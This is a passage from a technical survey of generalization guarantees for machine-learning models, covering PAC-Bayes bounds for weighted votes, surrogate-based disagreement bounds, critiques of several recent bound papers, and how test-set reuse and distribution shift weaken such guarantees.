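The objection to learned priors also applies to these results. On the hardest task, the Rényi divergence was only about 3 nats, so the posterior had hardly moved from a network trained on other data. The certificate is therefore close to a held-out bound for that network.

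### One drawn vote

In September 2026 Bastian and colleagues applied disintegration to votes. Training returns a Dirichlet posterior Q over lists of weights, and one list θ drawn from it defines a single fixed vote. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl( R̂(θ) ‖ R(θ) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(θ)/P(θ) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

R̂(θ) and R(θ) are the error rates of the vote itself. The Rényi version replaces the numerator with

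D_λ(Q‖P) + ((2λ − 1)/(λ − 1))·ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n)

With δ = 0.05 and λ = 1.5, the value used in their experiments, the middle term is 14.8 nats, compared with 3.0 nats in the log-ratio version.

The theorem assumes that the members and the prior do not depend on the sample. To use members learned from data, Bastian and colleagues split the sample into halves. They train a forest of decision trees on each half, then use the other half to choose that forest's voting weights and count its errors. This gives two votes, and the bound limits the average of their risks. That is not quite a guarantee for one vote, because an average of 16% could come from risks of 32% and zero. But the proof first bounds each vote separately, with δ/2 in place of δ, so a user who wants to deploy one of them can use that bound, which rests on half the examples.

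The table gives their results for five datasets. The members are decision stumps fixed in advance for the first three datasets and trees of random forests for the last two. Each bound is for a vote trained to minimise it. The last column gives the test error of the vote trained on the log-ratio bound.

| Dataset and total examples | Factor-two bound | Tandem bound | Stochastic vote | One drawn vote, log-ratio | One drawn vote, Rényi | Test error |
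|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haberman, 306 | 75.7% | vacuous | 42.2% | 51.5% | 54.8% | 26.8% |
| Mushrooms, 8,124 | 12.3% | 21.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 6.6% | 1.9% |
| ADULT, 32,561 | 46.9% | 53.3% | 24.8% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 24.1% |
| Pendigits, 10,992 | 21.7% | 17.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| MNIST, 70,000 | 47.2% | 44.8% | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.6% | 14.8% |

Removing the randomness loosens the guarantee by 0.1 points on MNIST and 2 on ADULT, but by 9 on Haberman, which has only 306 patients. All three new bounds are far below the factor-two and tandem bounds. The log-ratio version was tighter than the Rényi version on all 15 datasets, the reverse of what Viallard and colleagues found for neural networks. A vote has far fewer parameters than a network, so fluctuations in the ratio probably loosen the bound less. Training is faster than for the stochastic vote because each step needs the errors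 of only one vote. On ADULT it took 603 seconds instead of 1,795.

ADULT is a census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which about 24% of them do. The drawn votes had a test error of 24.07% with no variation over ten runs, the same error as a rule that puts everyone in the lower income group. Optimisation seems to have converged to that rule, and the bound of 26.8% is higher than the rule's error. The vote that minimised the tandem bound had a test error of 17.0%.

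The MNIST errors are probably higher than ordinary error rates. Bastian and colleagues followed the protocol of Zantedeschi and colleagues, who count an example as an error whenever at least half of the voting weight is wrong. With ten classes, the correct class can still win with less than half of the weight. For forests trained on the tandem bound, Leblanc and Germain report nearly the same bound as Bastian and colleagues (44.7%) but a test error of 4.4% instead of 14.3%. If the counting method explains this difference, the 16.0% certificate is close to the quantity it bounds but several times the error a user would see.

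### The partition bound

Leblanc and Germain convert an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on the Gibbs risk R(Q) into a bound for one chosen classifier. They use the identity that earlier explained the factor-two bound, R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a), which holds for any single classifier h. Here a and b are the Gibbs classifier's average errors on the examples that h classifies correctly and incorrectly, respectively. The right side falls as a or b rises, so an upper bound on R(h) requires lower limits on both. Leblanc and Germain show how to estimate these limits from data, but only for an h fixed beforehand, because this split of the examples depends on h. When h is chosen after seeing the data, they use limits that hold for any data.

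For an ordinary weighted vote, a is at least zero. The vote is wrong when the wrong members hold at least half of the weight, so b is at least the smallest total weight, no less than half, that any group of members can have. This total is the larger of the two sums when the weights are split into two groups as equally as possible. Finding that split is the number-partition problem, which is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but an off-the-shelf integer-programming solver was enough for their ensembles.

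With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the most even split is 0.6 against 0.4. Whenever the vote is wrong, members holding at least 0.6 of the weight are wrong, so the factor falls from 2 to 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 can be split evenly, so the factor is 2 again. In a large ensemble with spread-out weights, some split is nearly always close to even, so the factor is close to 2. It gets near 1 only when one member holds almost all the weight, and that member then decides every vote.

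A Dirichlet posterior can avoid this. If the draws stay close to the average weights, a drawn vote nearly always agrees with the average-weight vote, so b can be well above one half even when the weights are equal. For nine members, b is at least 0.64 when every α_j equals 1. When every α_j equals 10, b is at least 0.86, which gives a factor of 1.17, but the KL divergence is larger.

Training minimises the bound on R(Q). Leblanc and Germain then adjust the weights as long as the final bound improves. They set the smallest weights to zero, move weight from members with small weights to members with large ones, and rescale the total where the distribution allows it. The first two adjustments tend to concentrate the vote on fewer members.

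For each of 12 datasets, they reported results for the posterior that gave the lowest bound. The partition bound was at least as good as every alternative on all 12, and often about half the next best. The table compares it with the tandem bound.

| Dataset | Members | Tandem bound | Test error of that vote | Partition bound | Test error of that vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | stumps | 52.9% | 15.8% | 23.2% | 21.7% |
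| CODRNA | stumps | 47.4% | 11.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% |
| Mushrooms | stumps | 20.6% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| MNIST | trees | 44.7% | 4.4% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Pendigits | trees | 17.1% | 1.5% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| Sensorless | trees | 21.2% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

On the first four datasets, the vote with the tighter bound is the less accurate classifier. On ADULT, the tandem-weighted vote has the lower test error, but its bound is above 50%. The partition bound is within two percentage points of its vote's test error, but that vote makes over a third more mistakes than the tandem-weighted vote, and the bound is barely below the 24% error of always predicting the majority class.

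On MNIST, minimising the factor-two bound on forests gives a vote that is in effect a single tree, with an error of about 22% and a bound of 47.2% in Bastian and colleagues' table. The partition bound is 23.6%, exactly half, so the improvement comes from removing the factor of two from a vote that was no longer an ensemble. Leblanc and Germain also list the result with a Dirichlet posterior, which kept the ensemble and had a test error of 4.3% and a bound of 31.3%, about twice the stochastic vote's bound on the same data. Selecting by the lowest bound therefore reduced the bound by about eight points but chose a classifier with about five times the error.

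This trade-off does not appear on the Pendigits and Sensorless datasets. Votes over trees are so much better than single trees there that twice the stochastic vote's error is still below the best member's error, and the lowest bound selects a good ensemble.

Fresh examples would make the trade unnecessary. A fifth of ADULT is about 6,500 people, and with that many held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound 1.5 points above the measured error. The tandem-weighted vote, which is the more accurate classifier, would then have a bound of 17.3%, six points lower than the partition bound.

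### From trees to deep networks

None of the three vote methods has results with deep networks as members. The experiments used stumps for binary tasks, with ten thresholds per input feature and datasets of 3 to 123 features. They used random forests for the other tasks, with 200 trees in Leblanc and Germain's experiments. The datasets had between 306 and 70,000 examples. Leblanc and Germain leave neural networks to future work, and Viallard and colleagues certified single networks, not ensembles.

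Deep ensembles should suit these methods better than large sets of stumps do, because they have few members and each is accurate. For the 24 final ResNet20 networks in Hauptvogel and Igel's CIFAR-10 experiment, with 5,000 fresh images and a uniform Dirichlet prior, a posterior with every α_j equal to 10 has a KL divergence of about 18 nats from the prior. If one vote drawn from this posterior were wrong on 6.2% of the images, like the equally weighted vote, the log-ratio bound would be about 8.9%. The tandem bound was 25.7%, and the held-out bound for an ensemble fixed in advance is 7.9%. The log-ratio bound would be about one percentage point higher than the held-out bound because it allows the weights to be chosen on the same images.

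## Guarantees for models left as they were trained

Most nonvacuous bounds apply to a noisy or compressed version of the network a developer would deploy. Held-out bounds apply to the network itself, but they require labelled examples that were not used in training. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) presented held-out bounds as numerically tight for deep learning in general. Several recent methods are meant to certify the original network without extra labelled examples.

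### Borrowing a guarantee from a simpler model

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain certify a target model f using a surrogate model h that is simple enough to have a good bound of its own. If f mislabels an example, either h mislabels it too or the two models give different labels. So the risk of f is at most the risk of h plus the probability that they disagree. Unlabelled examples are enough to estimate this probability, because checking whether two models disagree does not require the correct label.

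The method has four steps:

1. Train the target in any way.
2. Train a surrogate with a method that provides a guarantee, such as sample compression, model compression or PAC-Bayes, and compute its bound.
3. Run both models on m unlabelled examples that played no part in training either of them, and count the k examples on which their labels differ.
4. Convert this count into an upper limit on the disagreement rate, and add it to the surrogate's bound.

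For the error rate, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the unlabelled examples,

R(f) ≤ R(h) + B(k, m, δ)

B is the binomial tail bound, here applied to k disagreements in m examples instead of to errors.

Suppose the surrogate's risk is at most 2.5%, with a failure probability of 0.025, and the surrogate and target disagree on 100 of 10,000 unlabelled images. With δ = 0.025, the bound B on their disagreement rate is 1.2%, so the target's risk is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence. The target's size does not affect the risk bound, because the theorem uses only the target's predicted labels.

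A poor surrogate h makes the bound loose even if the target f is excellent. An example that h gets wrong and f gets right counts twice, once as an error of h and once as a disagreement. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two risks, R(h) − R(f), so the bound is at least 2R(h) − R(f). If the surrogate has 15% error and the target has 6%, the bound is at least 24%.

### Results on images and reviews

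Bazinet and colleagues tested a convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They reserved 10,800 of the MNIST training images and about 9,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images to measure disagreement. The table gives their bounds on the target's error, which hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the labelled data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
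| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes network | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Network trained on a deliberately selected subset (best method) | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| Measured test error of the target | 0.5% | 5.8% |

The random-subset surrogate has the same architecture as the target, and its guarantee is an ordinary held-out bound on the labelled images it did not train on. The target can still train on these images, which would not be possible if they were held out to bound the target directly.

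The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also depend largely on held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues first trained these networks on 20% to 70% of the training set, then computed the bound on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the compressed change to the pretrained network was only 0.03 kilobytes and improved the network marginally, if at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate was only 1.6 nats from its prior.

In these experiments the reserved images did have labels. Testing the target directly on them would have given bounds of about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.5% on CIFAR-10, so doing without labels loosens the bound by about one percentage point on MNIST and eleven on CIFAR-10. The method makes sense when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. On MNIST, using more than one or two thousand unlabelled images improved the bound little.

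The experiments with language models used a different version of the method. The targets were DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates were pretrained models with a compressed adapter of about 2 kilobytes, trained to imitate the target's answers on the unlabelled reviews. This reduces disagreement between surrogate and target, but it makes the surrogate depend on the reviews used to measure that disagreement. A union bound over all possible surrogates restores the guarantee, but it counts the surrogate's code length twice.

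Both targets had error-rate bounds below 50%, the error rate of guessing. The bounds for the surrogates were 14.4% for DistilBERT and 25.1% for GPT-2. Bazinet and colleagues also bounded the Huber loss, a smooth measure of error in the predicted probabilities, which here ranges from 0 to 0.18. The bound was 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. The GPT-2 bound is higher than 0.08, the loss of a model that always gives both classes a probability of one half.

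The disagreement term by itself also bounds how much the error rate might change when a developer replaces a model with a version that stores each weight in 4 bits, even if neither model has a useful guarantee. For DistilBERT and GPT-2, that bound was about two percentage points.

### Applying the method to an ensemble

The theorem allows any target, so it covers ensembles, whether their members vote or average their probabilities. Nobody seems to have tested it on an ensemble, and *Bound to Disagree* uses only single networks as targets.

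One surrogate is a single member trained on part of the labelled data and tested on the rest, while the other members train on everything. Its error limits how tight the bound can be. For Hauptvogel and Igel's ResNet20 ensemble on CIFAR-10 (about 8.2% error per member, 6.2% for the vote), the bound would be at least 10.2% even with unlimited data. That limit is still far below the tandem bound of 25.7%. A smaller ensemble trained on part of the data might be a better surrogate, because it would probably be more accurate than a single network and agree with the full ensemble more often.

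### The dispute over partition-based bounds

Than and Phan, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, use neither a surrogate nor fresh labels. They divide the space of images into K regions and count how many of the n training images fall into each. Their bound is

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + (a term for how unevenly the images are spread) + (a term for the number of occupied regions)

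Than and Phan computed the bound for 30 networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, some of which have more than 600 million parameters. They used K = 200 regions and 95% confidence. All the bounds were nonvacuous, at between 40% and 56% when the regions had random centres in the space of images, and between 30% and 46% when the centres came from clustering the validation images. Than and Phan describe this as the first nonvacuous guarantee at such a scale for unmodified networks.

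Bazinet and colleagues call these guarantees vacuous. When they computed the bound for their own targets, they got 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, while guessing has an error of 90%. Both bounds are nonvacuous because they are below 100%, but the CIFAR-10 bound is worse than guessing and the MNIST bound is barely better. With random regions, the bounds were vacuous. They also objected that Than and Phan had formed the regions by clustering the training images, although the theorem requires regions that do not depend on the training set. The current version of Than and Phan's paper no longer does this.

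The two sets of numbers are compatible because the added terms shrink as n grows, and ImageNet has over twenty times as many training images as MNIST or CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures also agree with the formula, which adds 25.9 percentage points to the training error with 200 equally full regions, close to the 26.5 added with the best partition.

The main problem is that the bound adds the same amount to every network's training error, so it ranks networks by training error alone. With random centres, each of the 30 bounds equals the training error plus 36.65 percentage points. (For the other two partitions, the bounds for the last ten networks appear to be listed in the wrong order, but they fit the same pattern.) The bound is lowest for a vision transformer with 20.3% test error and higher for a RegNet with 11.8%.

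Zhang and colleagues' random-label experiment rules out a bound of this kind for trained networks. Their network had a training error of 4.8% on ImageNet with random labels. Changing the labels does not change which region an image falls into, so the bound would put the network's error at no more than about 41%, but its true error is 99.9%.

Than and Phan state that the model may depend on the sample, but one step of their proof wrongly treats the training images in each region as fresh draws for that model. This is true only if the model was fixed before the sample was drawn. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality is enough, and with 1.28 million images it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the training error. So although the ImageNet figures are below 100%, they are not valid guarantees for the networks listed.

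Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986, across six networks, between test error and a weighted sum of the errors in each region. They measured those regional errors on the validation set, so the correlation is unsurprising.

### Testing the representation

In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) represent each image by the list of numbers that the network's last hidden layer passes to its final layer. They classify a new image by a majority vote among the k labelled images with the nearest representations. This nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to train. What their theorems certify depends on where the network was trained.

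If a network was trained on other data, a held-out bound can be computed for the error of a k-nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the network's representations. The classifier stores the representations of 80% of the new dataset, and its mistakes are counted on the remaining 20%. The bound is slightly enlarged because seven values of k were tried. It does not cover the network with its own final layer, and it requires that the network's training did not use the new dataset. For DINOv2-L, an image model with 304 million parameters trained without labels, the bound was 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet. The measured errors were 0.9% and 20.9%.

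For a network trained on the dataset itself, Göring and colleagues certify the deployed network. They split the training data into five parts and train an additional network on each combination of four. For each of these they measure three rates:

- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier, using this network's representation, is wrong on the fifth part;
- how often that classifier disagrees with the network it is based on, also on the fifth part;
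- how often this network disagrees with the deployed one on separate unlabelled images.

The deployed network's risk is at most the sum of the upper limits on these rates. This bound applies the surrogate argument twice, first from the nearest-neighbour classifier to the additional network and then from that network to the deployed one. It assumes independent examples and unlabelled images that played no part in training, and it requires training five extra networks.

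| Data and network | Bound | Measured test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 44.6% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 99.3% | 37.1% |

These bounds hold with 95% confidence. The ResNet-18 bound on CIFAR-10 is lower than the 17.4% in *Bound to Disagree* for the same architecture, but the comparison is rough because that bound holds with 99% confidence and the two groups trained their networks differently.

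The nearest-neighbour step makes the bound looser. The additional network never saw the fifth part of the data, so one could count its mistakes there directly. If its error were 5%, adding the limit on its disagreement with the deployed ResNet-50 would give a bound of about 8% on CIFAR-10. The experiment's unlabelled images were the standard test images, whose labels would have given a held-out bound below 5%.

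The nearest-neighbour classifier also helps explain why a network generalises. Göring and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a penalty that pushed the representations of images from the same class apart. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, but test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour classifier got worse. A representation that groups images by class therefore seems to matter for generalisation, at least in these six-layer networks. They also added noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on the equally noisy representation was still 84% accurate. They suggest that the final layer's sensitivity to noise is one reason why PAC-Bayes bounds on weights are often loose.

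### A prior over datasets

In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, Vashishtha (2026) tries to make the KL divergence independent of the number of weights. The prior is a distribution over possible data distributions. Drawing one and training a network on it gives a random network, so the prior over data defines a prior over networks. The posterior works the same way but gives most of the probability to data distributions close to the training sample.

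A Dirichlet process is a distribution over probability distributions on the data space. However the space is divided into finitely many cells, the probabilities of the cells follow a Dirichlet distribution. Training applies the same fixed procedure to draws from the two Dirichlet processes, which cannot increase the KL divergence between them. The KL divergence between the two resulting distributions over networks is therefore at most that between the Dirichlet processes, whatever the size of the network.

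Vashishtha computed a bound for six networks on MNIST, using 256 cells. For a convolutional network with 4.2 million parameters, the bound was 8.8% and the test error was 0.8%. A standard PAC-Bayes bound with a Gaussian prior centred on zero was 947%.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would not certify that network, because it covers a randomised classifier that, for each prediction, draws a new data distribution from the posterior and trains a network on it. The experiments appear to use the training error of a single network trained in the ordinary way.

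The theorem also has a more basic flaw. The argument needs the divergence between the full Dirichlet processes, but Vashishtha uses the divergence between their probabilities for the 256 cells. Merging points into cells discards information, so this second divergence can only be smaller, and substituting it invalidates the upper bound. The reported bounds imply a divergence of about 900 nats for 256 cells. With a million equally likely cells and at most one training image in each, the same formula gives about 600,000 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. The divergence grows without limit as the cells get smaller.

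As with the partition-based bounds, the added term is the same for every network, so each of the six bounds equals the training error plus 8.70 points. The cells depend only on the images, so a network that had memorised random labels for the MNIST digits would also get a bound of about 9%, although its true error would be 90%.

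## What the guarantee assumes about the data

A held-out bound holds for any model, but it requires examples drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be used, and a loss with a known maximum. It covers only the choices that its formula counts. The PAC-Bayes, compression and vote bounds mostly share these conditions. The error count and sample size usually don't reveal a violation, so the formula still gives a reassuring number.

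### Examples that depend on one another

Suppose a test set of 10,000 images consists of 100 frames from each of 100 videos. If a network gets either every frame of a video right or every frame wrong, the set contains only 100 separate results. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality should add 12 percentage points to the test error, but a developer who enters n = 10,000 adds only 1.2. Several scans of one patient or hourly readings from one machine cause the same problem.

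If the groups are independent of one another, averaging the loss within each group and using the number of groups as the sample size restores the guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues did this by treating each document as one sample. Their later token-level bounds count every token, but they cover only the contexts in the sample.

A single long series has no independent groups. If its statistical behaviour is stable and its memory fades after a known time, one can cut it into blocks at least as long as that memory and use every other block, leaving the others as gaps. With 10,000 readings and a memory of 50 steps, this leaves 100 blocks, and the added term is again 12 points, plus a small correction for any remaining dependence. The length of the memory has to come from knowledge of the process, because a year of data, for example, gives no evidence about a ten-year cycle.

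### Averages and rare failures

The error rate always lies between 0 and 1, but the cost of an error may not. Suppose one case in 100,000 causes an accident that costs a million units. Accidents then cost ten units per case on average, but a sample of 10,000 cases contains no accident about 90% of the time, so its measured accident cost is zero. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid if the range of the cost is set to a million, but it then adds 12,000 units to the measured cost. Capping the cost gives a smaller bound, but only on the capped cost. Some bounds replace the cap with an assumption about the variance of the cost, but that assumption can't be checked on a sample without accidents.

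Even for plain error rates, a limit on the average does not restrict where the errors fall. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a classifier that misses every case and makes no other mistakes has an error rate of 1%.

A guarantee for the rare group requires a bound for that group alone. A random test set of 10,000 patients includes about 100 with the disease, and even if the classifier gets all of them right, the binomial tail bound on its error in this group is 3%. Lowering that to 0.1% takes about 3,000 patients with the disease and no mistakes, which means testing about 300,000 patients at random or seeking out people who have the disease. The groups also have to be chosen in advance or covered by a union bound.

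### Reusing the test set

The finite-class bound's allowance of 2.2 percentage points for comparing 1,000 models on 10,000 test examples is valid only if all the models are fixed before anyone sees a score. In practice, developers look at one model's score and then design the next model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the resulting error adaptive overfitting.

A simple attack shows how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. An analyst submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random on a two-class test set of 10,000 examples and learns each one's score, which is close to 50%. The analyst reverses the answers of those that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote scores about 60% on the test set, although its true accuracy is 50%. The allowance of 2.2 points fails because the analyst built the vote after seeing the scores. A valid bound has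 to cover all 2^1,000 votes the analyst could have built this way, which raises the allowance to 19 points.

One repair in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) is to count the possible outcomes of the whole procedure, which the paper does in terms of description length. The paper also gives an algorithm, based on differential privacy, that validates a large number of adaptively chosen hypotheses without overfitting the held-out set. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), mechanisms that add noise to the answers support quadratically more queries than the standard method in the worst case. However, they make scores less exact and require someone to control access to the test set. For benchmark series, *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests the simpler practice of keeping several test sets and turning the current one into a validation set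 after each round.

Ordinary developers do far less damage than the attacker above. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a study of a hundred Kaggle machine-learning competitions, using fresh test sets from the organisers, found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that in about 60% of runs, continued tuning of training settings did not lead to a choice that generalised worse.

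Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of tuning on the test set most directly, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five image and text benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random settings, then selected the best once by validation score and once by test score. Selecting by test score inflated average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on RTE, a small text dataset. In 35 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The rankings barely changed when every model had this advantage, but giving it to one model at a time let 18 of the 40 overtake a competitor.

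These results support trusting leaderboard rankings more than trusting a guarantee. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that random search is a weak form of adaptation, and that methods which learn from earlier scores could overfit more. They also cite a 2026 study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of drug-discovery leaderboards. For 30 settings fixed in advance, a valid correction is small anyway, raising the added term from 1.2 to 1.8 points on 10,000 test examples.

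Two papers partly explain why test set reuse has only a mild effect. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that models that make mostly the same mistakes behave like fewer distinct attempts on the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that overfitting is harder when there are more classes.

Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, the models kept their ranking, and a change in the images explains most of the drop. This change therefore lowered accuracy more than years of reusing the original test sets did, even though the new sets were meant to follow the same distribution.

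### When deployment differs from the sample

Suppose a classifier has a proved error limit of 8%, and after deployment a tenth of its cases are of a kind absent from the sample. The limit still applies to the other nine tenths if their distribution has not changed. The classifier may be wrong on every case of the new kind, so the overall limit is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 100% = 17.2%. If a quarter of the cases are of the new kind, the limit is 31%.

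A classifier's error rate can rise even if no new kinds of cases appear. Suppose a classifier errs on 30% of sick patients and 2% of healthy ones. Its overall error rate is 4.8% in a clinic where 10% of patients are sick and 13.2% in one where 40% are, although its error rate within each group is the same. If no type of case becomes more than c times as common as in the original distribution, the overall error rate is at most c times as large. Here c is 4, because sick patients are four times as common in the second clinic, so the limit is 19.2%. No such limit applies when an adversary chooses the inputs, because every input can then be one that the classifier gets wrong.

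Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, build the change of distribution into the bound. They consider two-class tasks with labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled ones from the new. Applying the earlier relation R(Q) = D/2 + T, where D is the members' disagreement and T their tandem loss, to both distributions gives

R_new(Q) ≤ R(Q) + ½·|D_new − D| + |T_new − T|

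Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the second term, but estimating the last term, the change in how often two members are both wrong on the same input, requires labels from the new distribution.

For the ten independent members in the earlier example, R(Q) is 5%, D is 8.6% and T is 0.7%. If they disagree on 20% of the new inputs, the first two terms add up to 10.7%. If they are also wrong together on 15% of the new inputs, their true average error is 25%, but this cannot be detected from the unlabelled data. In practice, Germain and colleagues assume that the last term is low and neglect it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also states that nobody can control or estimate this term without labels from the new distribution.

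They also proved a second bound. In its simplest case it reads

R_new(Q) ≤ ½·D_new + β·T + η

Here β is the largest factor by which any type of case becomes more common. η accounts for cases that the old distribution could not produce, and is at most their share of the new data, such as the tenth in the 17.2% example. With D_new = 20%, β = 3 and η = 10%, the members' average error is at most 22.2%, so the factor-two bound limits the vote's error to 44.4%. Because β multiplies only the tandem loss, a moderate β raises these limits only slightly when members rarely fail together on the old data.

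However, β and η are also unknown. Unlabelled data can provide estimates if the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not. That is itself an assumption, and estimating how common each type of photograph is would be very hard. Germain and colleagues treat β as a setting to tune, which is reasonable for training but does not produce a guarantee.

Averaging over the posterior improves on an older bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which measures the distance between the two distributions by the pair of models whose disagreement changes most from one to the other. If the networks are flexible enough to tell clean images from cloudy ones, some pair of them agrees on every clean image and disagrees on every cloudy one. The distance is then 1, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous.

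### Slow drift

In an online forum discussion of a post about neural-network theory, one reader suggested that bounds that need no validation set, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, would be most useful when data are not identically distributed. The reader argued that a time series may in effect be a single data point, so holding out part of it for validation is questionable, and an overconfident model can then fail badly in use. The post's author replied that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in this case too, unless one assumes something about how quickly the distribution changes. Under that assumption, the model's recent performance may already give a good bound. The reader answered that looser assumptions might be enough, because the speed and manner of the change can be estimated from data.

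Suppose the probability of any event changes by at most 0.1 percentage points a day, and a developer obtains 100 independent labelled cases a day for a model that stays fixed. Averaging the error over the last 25 days adds 2.4 points for sampling and 1.3 points for drift, so tomorrow's risk is at most 3.7 points above the recent error rate. A longer window lowers the sampling term and raises the drift term. A PAC-Bayes bound on the same data would need the same drift term and a KL term as well. Past data carry information about drift, but using it to bound tomorrow's error assumes that the pattern of change will continue, which a sudden break would violate.

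### Deep ensembles under shift

Without labels from the new distribution, developers often rely on methods that hold up well in tests, and deep ensembles have a good record. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared ensembles of ten networks with several Bayesian and other methods on images, text and advertising data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the test images were distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. With every method, accuracy and calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) worsened as the distortion grew. Ensembles did best on most measures, and five members gave most of the benefit. Adjusting a network's confidence using clean validation data worked well on clean test data but not under strong distortion.

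*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern, with larger numbers, for ResNet-18 networks tested on CIFAR-10 and on the most heavily distorted version of its test images. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| | Error, clean images | Error, distorted images | Calibration error, clean | Calibration error, distorted |
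|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.9% | 44.2% | 3.4 points | 32.3 points |
| Deep ensemble | 4.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 points | 20.6 points |

A held-out bound computed from the 10,000 clean test images would limit the ensemble's error to 6.0%. Its error on the distorted images is seven times that limit. The ensemble still has a lower error than the single network on these images, but by less than two percentage points, while the distortion raises error by 38 points.

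Artificial distortions may be a poor guide to real changes, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied eight tasks with natural shifts, including new hospital scanners and different locations for wildlife cameras. They trained 420 models and formed ensembles of three. Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members with every calibration method, and adjusting each member's confidence before combining the members worked best. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original distribution. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that ensembles helped only partly on satellite images obscured by cloud, leaving large calibration errors.

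### Why agreement is not a guarantee

On the original distribution, how often an ensemble's members agree is a good indication of how often they are right. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average test error of 33.6%, and pairs of them disagreed on 34.8% of test images. The paper proves that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated.

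If a two-class ensemble is calibrated, the rate at which two random members disagree equals the error rate of a random member. Consider the inputs for which 80% of the members choose class A. Calibration means that A is correct for 80% of these inputs. Two random members disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them, and a random member is wrong on 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the distribution shifts so that A is correct for only half of the inputs with this 80–20 split, the disagreement is still 32% but the error is 50%. When all members agree, the disagreement is zero whatever the error.

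Disagreement therefore estimates the error only where calibration holds, and calibration fails under strong shift, as the table shows. Checking calibration on the new distribution requires labelled examples, as the 2021 paper notes, and anyone who has those can compute a held-out bound directly, without assuming anything about how the distribution changed.

Members trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes. When one of Hauptvogel and Igel's ResNet20 networks was wrong, a second was also wrong about 59% of the time, even without any shift. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained copies of a network from the same starting weights on different parts of the data. Copies that settled in the same low-loss region of weight space made the same mistakes more often than copies that settled in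 different regions. Separate random starting weights, as in an ordinary deep ensemble, therefore help, but they do not add types of example that were missing from every member's training data.

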